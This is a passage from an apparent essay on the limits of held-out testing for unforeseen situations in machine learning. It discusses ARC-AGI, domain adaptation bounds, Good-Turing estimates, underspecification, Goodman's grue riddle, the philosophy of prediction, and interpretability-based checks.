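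The third step is easy in most of these tests, because the recording shows where everyone went. In the test with many irrelevant road users, however, the researchers delete those road users from the withheld scenes and still count the recorded path as correct. This is fair only if the people who labelled them irrelevant were right, so the test partly measures agreement with the labellers' judgement. Across five models, the error in the predicted end point was 21% higher on these altered scenes than on familiar ones, compared with less than 1% higher under a uniform split.

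The choice of c also matters because f has to put any two cases with the same description on the same side of the split. The wholesaler's labels don't record whether a pear is wax, so no rule based on them can put all the wax pears in the test and leave all the real ones in training.

### Held-out values of a known feature

Zhou (2026), in *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, is unusually explicit about this limit. A world model is a program that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, so that it can plan ahead. Zhou trained world models on six small simulated tasks, each with a hidden feature that the program had to infer. In one task, the program balances a pole whose mass it cannot observe. The masses were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in training, and 0.6 and 1.4 in the shifted test. In another, the program searches a grid for a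 goal that was in one of three corners during training and in the fourth during the test.

With Zhou's preferred training method, success at balancing the pole fell from 82% with familiar masses to 74% with new ones. With a rival method, it fell from 72% to 47%. Zhou describes the result as extrapolation to new values of a known factor, and says the tests cover values and combinations "under a known structural vocabulary". The program had never trained on a mass of 1.4, but Zhou had already chosen to vary mass.

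The vocabulary also shaped the training. The simulator ran extra trials that changed or revealed a hidden feature, and the method used the results to teach the program which situations differ in ways that matter. On the grid task, the program reached the goal in the new corner 80% of the time. When Zhou removed the trials that revealed the goal's position, it succeeded only 41% of the time. Someone with the same simulator who had not thought of the goal's position would have got the lower figure without knowing why. This is one simulated task, but it gives some idea of how far the success rate can fall when designers leave an important feature off the list.

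### Unforeseen cases, combinations and axes

Designers can easily include individual cases they did not foresee, because a program that generates SCAN commands or traffic scenes will produce thousands that nobody has looked at.

A test can also include combinations its designers did not foresee. For CFQ, a search program chose which combinations to withhold from the training data, but it could only choose among combinations of the 443 rules that the researchers had written.

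The argument is about unforeseen axes, and even here it is too strong as stated. Designers who choose the function do not necessarily foresee the novelty, because withheld cases usually differ from the others in ways the function does not record. SCAN's test on long outputs selects cases only by length, yet it also removes every phrase like "jump around left thrice" from training. If most wax fruit happened to appear in crowded bowls, withholding crowded bowls would also withhold most of the wax fruit.

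The road-layout test raises a further difficulty, because whether its designers foresaw this kind of novelty depends on how broadly one describes it. The test's function turns each road map into a network of points and lines and then into a list of numbers. A clustering program groups similar lists, and the most distinct groups go into the test. One withheld scene is a fast, straight road with few crossings. Navarro and colleagues had foreseen that road layout would vary, but the program picked out the particular layouts. A description as broad as "different in some way" would make every future case foreseen, while one as narrow as a photograph's exact arrangement of pixels would make every case unforeseen.

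A workable standard in between is that a designer has foreseen an axis if she could have used it to sort cases before seeing the ones in question. By this standard, Navarro and colleagues foresaw differences in road layout, because they had a function that measures them, but the wholesaler's staff did not foresee wax fruit.

The argument concerns the people who design the test, but other people may have developed the model. A test of developer-aware generalization requires only that the developers did not foresee the novelty. An examiner who thinks of wax pears can therefore use them in such a test if the wholesaler's programmers did not think of them.

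### Tests written by another team

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when the same people build the competing programs and the test. The test compares a central planning program with two kinds of simulated market in artificial economies of 150 industries. It scores overall harm by combining shortages, inequality, pollution and other problems. The planner scored better than both kinds of market in all ten economies used for development and all five held-out ones.

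But four of the five held-out economies were of types already used in development, and the fifth differed mainly in having 55% higher demand in about a tenth of its industries. All five also had the flaw that the planner set a production target for every industry, including those with no firms. The program assigned 140 firms to the 150 industries at random, so the chance that a given industry got no firm was (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 0.39. The expected number of industries without a producer was therefore about 59, and the economy that Fernández Salguero checked had 61.

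The planner also won in all hundred additional economies from the same generator. These were new cases, but they all had the same flaw, so testing on them could not reveal it. Fernández Salguero found the flaw by examining how the program worked.

He recommends freezing the code of the competing programs and then having an independent team design some of the test economies, with different supply networks, technologies and behaviour. Freezing the code stops the developers from adapting to the new cases, and the outside team may think of something they missed. This is only a proposal, so no results show how much an outside team would find. The team would still have to use the same kinds of input and output as the programs, and a rule for comparing the programs. It might also have read the same research as the developers and share their blind spots.

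### ARC

The most sustained attempt to surprise developers is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid results from applying a hidden rule to the first, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say that nobody should be able to prepare for any of the tasks, so people write each one by hand with its own rule, and the tasks for official scoring are private.

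ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used harder rules, often with several steps. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid pairs with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the goal. The early scores in this table come from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2026 scores for the second and third versions come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results published on December 4.

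| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, contest winner, 2020 | 53.5%, contest winner, 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, contest winner, 2025 | 91.25%, contest winner, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | below 1%, leading models, March 2026 | 81.2% with the standard set-up and 100% with another, December 2026 |

Keeping tasks private stops developers from memorizing the answers, but they can still prepare for the type of task. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can have a model invent new tasks in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. If the invented tasks cover the possibilities densely enough, a private task will resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended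 it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in the number code that ARC files use for colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that training.

Much smaller programs have also benefited from the published format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, whose design preserves the rows and columns of the grids. ARC's designers also announce what knowledge the tasks assume, which they call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide or that shapes can be symmetrical. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*,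 wrote detectors for such patterns into a program without any neural network, and it solved 13% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Both results are on public tasks, so they are weaker evidence than private scores, but nobody could have built either program this way without knowing the test's format.

With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the novelty deeper. A studio designed each game to differ from existing video games and from the studio's other games. The designers checked for overlap by comparing programs that solve the games. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Suppose each separate solution has 100 lines. A joint solution of 90 lines would suggest that the games are too similar, while one of 150 lines would not. This rule lets designers require a difference without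 specifying what it should be. However, it compares the games only with each other, not with what a model has practised.

The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 come closest to an independent team's test of models that were already finished. Leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, although people could solve every game. Part of the problem was the software that connected the models to the games, so we can't conclude from these scores alone that the models could not handle novelty their developers had not foreseen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, a model from the middle of the year, scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with these settings, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official software.

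By September, the next model had almost solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

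This is impressive evidence that a model can work out rules its developers have never seen. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on games of this type, which developers could begin once the format was public. Developers could also foresee much about the private games. Each one uses a 64-by-64 grid, 16 colours and a handful of possible actions. It assumes only core knowledge, contains no letters or numbers, and takes a person about 20 minutes at most. The score depends on the number of actions taken. The studio's staff knew even more, because they had invented every rule and tested it on people. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests unforeseen rules within a known format, and the rules are unforeseen only to the model and its developers.

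Each new version of ARC has changed something that earlier ones kept fixed. Faisal reports that the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 and wants its tasks to require new ideas instead of known ones, but someone will still have to decide which ideas count as new.

### Letting events supply the novelty

A test on data from after the model's training ended is a clear exception to the claim that a split's designers must have foreseen the novelty in it. Such a test fits the formal scheme, with the date as the description and a cut-off as the rule, but the date does not indicate what will change. In Søgaard and colleagues' experiment with newspaper headlines, a model trained on older news lost accuracy partly because newspapers had started to write "US" instead of "U.S.". This change would have affected the score whether or not anyone had thought of punctuation as something that might vary.

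Designers still decide what to record and how to score it. Suppose the wholesaler tests the program on next winter's photographs, and some of them show wax pears from a shop display. The clerk who labels them can enter only a colour and a kind, so she writes "green pear". The program also answers "green pear" and gets full marks. The test has included a kind of case that nobody foresaw, but nobody notices, and the score would be the same if the pears were real. If the clerk asks what a wax pear should count as, the staff learn something important, but from her question rather than from the score.

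Past events can also serve as tests if the model has no information about them. Fernández Salguero suggests choosing a historical episode, such as a fuel crisis, setting up the model with data from before it, and comparing the model's predictions with what happened. He would include details such as import capacity, stocks, regulated prices and smuggling. This would be much more realistic than his artificial economies, where a "historical" fuel crisis was a set of numbers entered by the programmer. But a designer who picks a fuel crisis already knows what kind of event it was, and therefore which records to collect, so the designer has foreseen the novelty even if the model has no information about it.

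Designers can avoid this by waiting for future events, but that takes time and gives them less control. They cannot make a surprising event happen, and an uneventful year may contain none. They also observe each year only once, so they cannot tell whether a different year would have exposed a different weakness.

### Searching for failures

A program can also look for cases where a model fails. The failures it can find depend on where it searches and what counts as a failure.

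Fernández Salguero's study includes a program that searches for conditions in which the planner does worse than the market. It varies the severity of ten problems, including faulty data, cyberattacks, corruption and slow administration, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It found no such conditions in 18 steps in each of five types of economy. In the closest case, the planner's harm score was 96% of the market's under the least favourable weighting of the harms. Eighteen steps are few for ten dimensions, so a longer search might have found conditions in which the planner does worse.

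The simulation sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in all circumstances, so the search program could not have found a violation however long it ran, even though it gave extra weight to them. The programmer had assumed this result from the start, so it is not evidence that the planner is safe in this respect.

Searches that look for a more general sign of failure can find problems that nobody imagined. The ARC studio had a program make up to a million random moves in each game and watched for crashes and malformed screens. A crash is easy to recognize whatever its cause, so the designers did not have to guess what would cause one. Salaudeen and colleagues' search through chest X-rays went further, finding a large group of failures with no clear common feature. A search can therefore find an axis before anyone has named it, provided it can reach affected cases and detect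 a sign of the failure.

Finding a general sign of failure is often the hard part. Software that crashes has clearly failed, but a program that labels a wax pear "pear" gives an ordinary-looking answer, and whether that answer is wrong depends on a decision the wholesaler hasn't made.

### How economists model the unforeseen

Economists have a similar problem when they model people who have not thought of everything. Their standard model starts with a list of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. People may not know which state is the real one, but the list covers every possibility.

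In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that such a model leaves no room for unawareness. Suppose the wholesaler's staff are unaware of wax fruit, and let U stand for the fact that they are. Someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it, so the staff are unaware of U. Someone who is unaware of a thing also doesn't know that she doesn't know it, so the staff don't know that they don't know U. But nobody can know that she is unaware of one particular thing, since that would require thinking of it. "The staff don't know U" is therefore true in every state on the list. The standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so the staff do know that they don't know U. This is a contradiction, so the staff in the model cannot be unaware of wax fruit.

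Dropping the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state does not help much. If people still know the consequences of what they know, anyone unaware of one thing knows nothing.

The theorem is about knowledge, but the set of descriptions in a systematic split has a similar limitation. Every case fits one of the descriptions, and a case with an unlisted feature gets the same description as an otherwise identical case without it. Later models avoid the contradiction by using several lists. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2006), Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper gave some people richer lists than others, so that one person can reason about something another has never considered. An outside examiner, for example, may have thought of wax pears when the wholesaler's staff have not. Nobody in the model needs to have the richest list.

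Another approach is to study what people do when they suspect that their list is incomplete. They tend to keep their options open. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini modelled this in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), building on earlier work by David Kreps. In the simplest version, the value of a set of options is

V = Σ w(s) × (value of the best available option in s)

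where each s is a way the person might later come to rank the options, and w(s) is its weight. Suppose the wholesaler can rely on the program, keep workers who sort by hand, or pay for both. In one possible future, the program is worth 10. In another, it is worth nothing. Hand sorting is worth 4 in both. With equal weights, the program alone is worth 5, hand sorting alone is worth 4, and having both is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The wholesaler should be willing to pay up to 2 to keep the workers, and nobody has to say what event would make the program useless.

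This explains why a person might prepare for something she can't describe. But her choices are the same as those of someone who has foreseen every way her preferences might change and is waiting to learn which change will occur. So the model can represent how unforeseen events affect her choices, but it doesn't establish that anything was unforeseen.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked instead how beliefs should change when somebody discovers a new possibility. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), they derived the rule that the relative odds of the old possibilities should stay the same:

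new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If the staff expected 90% of deliveries to be apples and 10% pears, and they now give wax fruit a probability of 5%, the probabilities of apples and pears become 85.5% and 9.5%. The rule keeps the odds of apples against pears at nine to one, but it does not determine the 5%. It can also seem wrong. If wax fruit always came in the shape of pears, its discovery might reasonably change what the staff believe about pears.

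Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) deals with people who expect to be surprised. It adds a consequence called "none of the above" to the list. In this model, a state specifies what each available action would lead to, so with n actions and m known consequences there are mⁿ states. If the wholesaler has two actions and can imagine two consequences, profit and loss, there are 2² = 4 states. Adding "none of the above" makes 3² = 9, five of which contain the unknown consequence. A person can assign some probability to those five states and a value to the unknown consequence, high if she looks forward to it and low if she dreads it. The theory shows how to infer these attitudes from her choices, but it doesn't determine which attitudes are correct.

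A company can expect surprises without being able to list them. It can prepare for them by keeping people on hand, limiting what a program is allowed to do, or setting money aside. But it cannot turn the expectation into a test case, because a test case needs a specific input, such as a photograph, and a right answer to compare with the program's reply.

### The version that survives

A test can contain a kind of novelty its designers did not foresee. Newspaper punctuation, the missing phrases in SCAN and the unexplained group of X-rays are all examples, and two of the three came from splits that somebody had defined in advance by a simple rule. The argument that this is impossible wrongly assumes that training and test cases differ only in the feature named in the rule.

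Designers can create conditions in which unforeseen kinds of novelty are likely to turn up, but they cannot choose which kinds or know beforehand whether a given test will contain any. They also cannot make a test representative of unforeseen situations the way shuffling makes a test representative of a data set, because they have no list of those situations to draw from.

A weaker version of the premise about right answers also holds. People can decide on the right answer after seeing an unexpected case, as the clerk might with the wax pear. But a score computed by a fixed rule reflects only the failures that the rule can detect. The count of the planner's rights violations would have stayed at zero however much testing was done. So how much a test can reveal about unforeseen novelty depends partly on whether anyone examines the cases and answers as well as the score.

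Private tasks and outside teams test a model on cases its developers did not foresee, which is enough to find out whether the model merely benefits from its developers' preparation. Searches that use a general sign of failure, and data from after the model was finished, can also turn up cases that the test's designers did not foresee. Of these two, later data depend least on human choice, because a search is confined to cases that somebody has already collected or knows how to generate. But later data are also the slowest to arrive, so a company that wants to know about next winter's fruit before next winter cannot use them.

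## What can held-out success support about unforeseen situations?

A company that cannot wait for next winter's photographs has to rely on the tests it already has. Any conclusion it draws from them about untested cases depends on assumptions, and a broader conclusion needs more of them. Suppose the fruit wholesaler's program has passed every test so far. The staff might draw any of these conclusions, which run from the best supported to the least:

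| Conclusion about the program | Assumption that this step adds |
|---|---|
| It will do as well on more cases like the tested ones. | The later cases are exchangeable with the tested ones, and nobody used the test scores to choose the program. |
| It will handle other combinations of familiar colours and fruits. | The untested combinations require nothing that the tested ones did not. |
| It will work at a second warehouse. | Some program can be accurate at both warehouses, and programs that agree at the first rarely disagree at the second. |
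| It will cope with the next kind of novelty. | The kinds already tested are like a random draw from the kinds that matter. |
| It will cope with any situation at all. | It has learned the rule the staff intended, and that rule gives the right answer everywhere. |

Hoeffding's inequality justifies the first conclusion. The second often fails, even though it sounds modest. For example, Pruthi and colleagues found that small Transformers trained only on final answers got almost nothing right on new sequences of familiar operations that computed functions absent from training. The third has its own mathematical theory.

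### A bound on error in another place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare a source, which supplies the training data, with a target, where people will use the model. Let H be the set of models that the learning method could have produced. Apart from a margin for luck in sampling, every model in H satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

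The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two models in H give different answers can differ between source cases and target cases. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves, so it is small only if some model is accurate on both source and target cases.

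The proof compares the wholesaler's program with the model that achieves λ, here called the joint best. The program can be wrong on the target only where the joint best is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, and they can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates to ½d gives the bound. If the program's error at the first warehouse is 8%, ½d is 5 percentage points and λ is 3 percentage points, its error at the second warehouse is at most 16%.

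The staff can measure the first term with labelled photographs from the first warehouse. They can estimate the second without labels, roughly by training another program to guess which warehouse a photograph came from. The less accurate the best such program is, the smaller the divergence. But λ includes error on the second warehouse's photographs, so the staff cannot estimate it without labels for those photographs. They have to assume that λ is small, and if it is large, the bound guarantees nothing.

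*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which that assumption fails badly. Suppose that 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points alternate along a line. The right answer is 0 for every source point and 1 for every target point. Each available model cuts the line at one place and answers 1 to the left of the cut and 0 to the right. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so ½d is only 0.001. A model that answers 0 for every source point gets all of them right but gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target points wrong. Here λ is 0.999, and no one could detect this from the source data and the unlabelled target points.

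The same paper proves that, without labelled target data, no learning method can guarantee success unless both the divergence and λ are small, even when the correct answer for each individual case stays the same. This is a worst-case result, and the researchers note that people, animals and machines often do carry what they have learned from one setting to another.

Enlarging H does not help either. A larger set is more likely to contain a model that is accurate in both places, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of models that disagree, which raises d. For a large neural network, the bound can become too loose to give a useful number, though it still shows what an evaluator has to assume.

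The staff could label fifty photographs from a second warehouse as a check, but they have no photographs of an unforeseen situation, so they cannot estimate d or λ for it.

### Twenty-one trials, not 21,000

The fourth conclusion in the table concerns kinds of novelty, so an evaluator who wants to support it should count kinds. COGS tests 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each. For this purpose, a model that gets every sentence right has passed 21 trials, because the sentences within a kind test much the same ability. A thousand sentences with "hedgehog" and similar words as objects give a precise score for that kind but very little information about the next one. Counting all 21,000 sentences as independent trials would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.014%, which would overstate the evidence about new kinds.

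If the model fails on a share p of all kinds, the chance that it passes 21 randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)²¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

A model with a perfect record on COGS could still fail on up to about 13% of new kinds of case. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to pass about 300 kinds without a failure.

Even the 13% upper bound holds only if the 21 kinds were a random sample of those that matter, and Kim and Linzen chose theirs by considering how people generalize. The number 21 also depends partly on how the evaluator divides the kinds. An evaluator who counted only two, lexical and structural, would have two successes and an upper bound of 78%. Without a full list of kinds to sample from, the calculation is more useful for showing how little we can conclude from a record without failures than for estimating a real failure rate.

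Rare kinds of cases can make a forecast wrong even when the test and the later cases come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

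One method tries to forecast a language model's worst failures on prompts rarer than those tested. It gives each test prompt a risk score, such as the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word, then fits a straight line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This can happen when the test leaves out a kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the other kinds. But the scores can also curve upwards even without a separate kind of prompt, so the result does not show how much of the error came from missing kinds.

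Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can work if a model's scores on those inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They therefore train the model so that its scores follow the line more closely. For one small language model, this typically cut the squared error of the forecast on toxic prompts to about a third. But the training needs a large pool of prompts, and the experiments provide no evidence about kinds of prompts missing from the pool.

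### How often will something new turn up?

It is possible to estimate how often new kinds will appear without knowing what they are. I. J. Good published the standard method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It requires a log of past situations, sorted into kinds. If n₁ of the n logged situations are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about

n₁ / n

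Suppose the warehouse has logged 1,000 situations, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The next situation then has about a 3% chance of being of a new kind. This estimate comes from treating each logged situation in turn as if it were the latest. It would have been new if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 30 out of the 1,000.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next situation is exchangeable with the logged ones, so it can be far too low if the warehouse changes its suppliers. It also depends on someone recognizing a new kind, since a clerk who enters a wax pear as "green pear" leaves n₁ unchanged.

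The estimate limits the effect that new kinds can have on average, which is to add at most about 3 percentage points to the chance of an error on the next case. It doesn't show how the program will act when something new arrives. The limit may be enough for a wholesaler who loses a few cents on a mislabelled pear, but not where one mistake can be a disaster.

### Equal scores, different models

A held-out score also doesn't show which of many possible models the developers have trained. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. These models may behave differently on other data, and the score can't be used to predict which behaviour will occur.

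Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which one infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. At first, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and the early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 1.1 and D is 1, the rate is 0.1. If β is 0.15 and D is 20, it is also 0.1. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, including any days kept back for testing. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

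1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

which is 0.4% for the first version and 30% for the second. More days from the early phase would not help to choose between them.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in real systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines every random choice during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

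This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because those lines compare models of very different accuracy, and these 50 copies were nearly equal. All the copies lost about 56 points on pixelated pictures, and the seed accounts only for the differences of a few points between them. Underspecification explains why a score cannot distinguish the copies, but it does not explain most of the loss they share.

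In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained speech-recognition model on 460 hours of audiobooks six times, using a different random seed each time. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error.

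All six copies started from identical weights, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the training examples and dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. Most of the variation remained when dropout was disabled, which suggests that it came mainly from the order of the examples.

More training data does not reliably remove the variation between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied how unequally the system served different groups of speakers, and found that this inequality also varied with the seed. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings made the variation larger. Increasing it to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

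In the domain adaptation bound, underspecification appears in the divergence term. Two models that agree on the source and disagree on the target make d large, even if a perfect model exists and λ is zero. We can therefore check for underspecification without knowing the correct answers, by training several copies of a model and comparing their outputs on new cases. D'Amour and colleagues found that, on average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary test photographs and to 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings. Frequent disagreement is a good warning, but agreement is less informative because all the copies may make the same mistake, such as labelling a wax pear as a pear.

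### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a more general form of this difficulty in the mid-twentieth century. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gem expert has examined many emeralds before some time t, and all were green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald examined after t will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

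Holding out a third of the emeralds as a test would not help, because the expert would examine those before t too. An evaluator who asks about a new situation faces a similar problem, because any number of rules give the right answer on every case in the training and test data and differ only on cases outside both.

Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a second word, "bleen", by swapping the two colours. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so the form of the words does not show which of them to trust. His own solution was that people rightly prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those they have often used for predictions in the past.

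The riddle applies to all learning from experience, including a gem expert's, so by itself it gives no special reason to distrust a trained model. The relevant difference is that people have long experience of which colour patterns continue, and much less of which rules a neural network tends to learn. The speech experiment suggests that even an arbitrary factor, such as the order of the training examples, can affect which rule a network learns.

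### Which successes count for more?

Held-out testing assumes that a correct answer counts for more if the model did not train on it. Philosophers have debated a similar claim about scientific theories since the nineteenth century. They call a theory's fit with the facts "prediction" if those facts played no part in its construction, and "accommodation" if someone built the theory to fit them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill found it strange that scientists should give such predictions much weight. John Maynard Keynes later argued that timing adds nothing, and that people who propose a theory in advance usually have other grounds for it, which make it more credible.

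Patrick Maher makes the case for prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's forecast of the last toss more. Maher argues that this person probably has a reliable method, because the odds against guessing 99 tosses by luck are about 6 × 10²⁹ to one.

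In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Both forecasts then seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern. Advance prediction therefore seems to matter as a sign that the results are connected in a way that will continue.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued that someone who builds a theory around known data may fit the noise as well as the pattern, and that successful prediction is evidence against this. By this account, which fits machine learning closely, held-out success is good evidence that a model has not merely fitted the chance features of its training data. But it is no evidence against the model relying on a feature that the training and test data share, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

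In his account of accommodation, John Worrall argues that if scientists use a result to fill in a missing detail of a theory, the result supports the completed theory only for someone who already has reason to accept the rest. Similarly, a high score on SCAN's "jump" split from a network designed for that split supports the design only if there is independent reason to think its built-in assumption holds more widely. CGPS, one such network, failed on CFQ, which was evidence that its assumption did not hold more widely.

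Deborah Mayo instead judges a test of a claim by its severity. A severe test is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. A claim built to fit the data can still pass such a test. For example, a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the scores themselves, but an incorrect average would not fit them.

By this standard, one test can be severe for one claim and worthless for another. Suppose the wholesaler measures an error of 8% on 3,000 random photographs. If the true error were 12%, a measured error that low would occur less than once in a billion tests, so the claim that the true error is below 12% has passed a severe test. But this was not a severe test of the claim that the program can tell wax fruit from real fruit, because the photographs included no wax fruit and a program without that ability would have done just as well.

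Severity also explains why a compositional split can provide better evidence than a random one, even though it represents later cases less well. A network that merely joins stored phrases can pass a random split of SCAN but will fail on the combinations that a compositional split withholds, so the compositional split is a more severe test of the claim that the network has learned what "twice" means.

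The last conclusion in the table, that the program will cope with any situation, is different because a program could handle everything in the tests and still fail somewhere else. Passing the tests cannot rule this out, however many there are.

### Can knowledge of the mechanism help?

All these arguments are based only on a model's inputs and outputs, and the main reply is that people can also study how the model works. The epidemic example shows why this could help. Early case counts cannot distinguish a peak of 0.4% from one of 30%, but doctors can follow patients and measure how long they stay infectious. If patients stay infectious for 20 days, the first forecast is wrong, whatever its score on past data.

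Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on the language model Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). One of their five tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had established that language models do this roughly by working out whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned, then copying the name in that position.

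To judge whether the model has answered a new sentence correctly, the researchers copy the part of its internal state that stores the position and insert it while the model processes an old sentence that it normally completes correctly. If the stored position is "first", the model should now complete the old sentence with the name that appears first in that sentence. They repeat this with several old sentences. If the model responds as expected, it probably processed the new sentence in the usual way, and its answer is probably right.

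When the researchers replaced the names with names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The method picked out the wrong answers with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. The method outperformed the others they compared on eight of ten altered tests. Its advantage was smaller or absent on tasks whose mechanism researchers only partly understood. On one of these, with lengthened prompts, the model's confidence did better, at 0.93 against 0.86.

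This is good evidence for the reply, and the method has an advantage over a split because it needs neither a list of future changes nor the right answers to new cases. But Huang and colleagues altered only details that leave the correct rule unchanged, such as spelling, wording or the currency sign. The method detects when a model stops working in its usual way, but it would not detect when the usual way no longer gives the right answer. For example, a program that mistakes a wax pear for a real one, using the same process it uses for real pears, would pass the check.

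There is a second difficulty. Researchers discover a mechanism by studying examples, so they also have to generalize from those examples to others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well such claims carry over. They looked for circuits, small parts of a network that can do a task without the rest. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, for example with three people instead of two or with passive sentences, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Then they checked whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another. Across three language models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

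| Did each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes, in both directions | 43 |
| In one direction only | 86 |
| In neither direction | 7 |

In one task, a model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what a certain box contains. In one model, researchers used questions about the first object to find a circuit for this task. The circuit reproduced 93% of the full model's preference for the right answer on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. A researcher who had studied only questions about the first object could easily have believed that the circuit was how the model looks things up in general.

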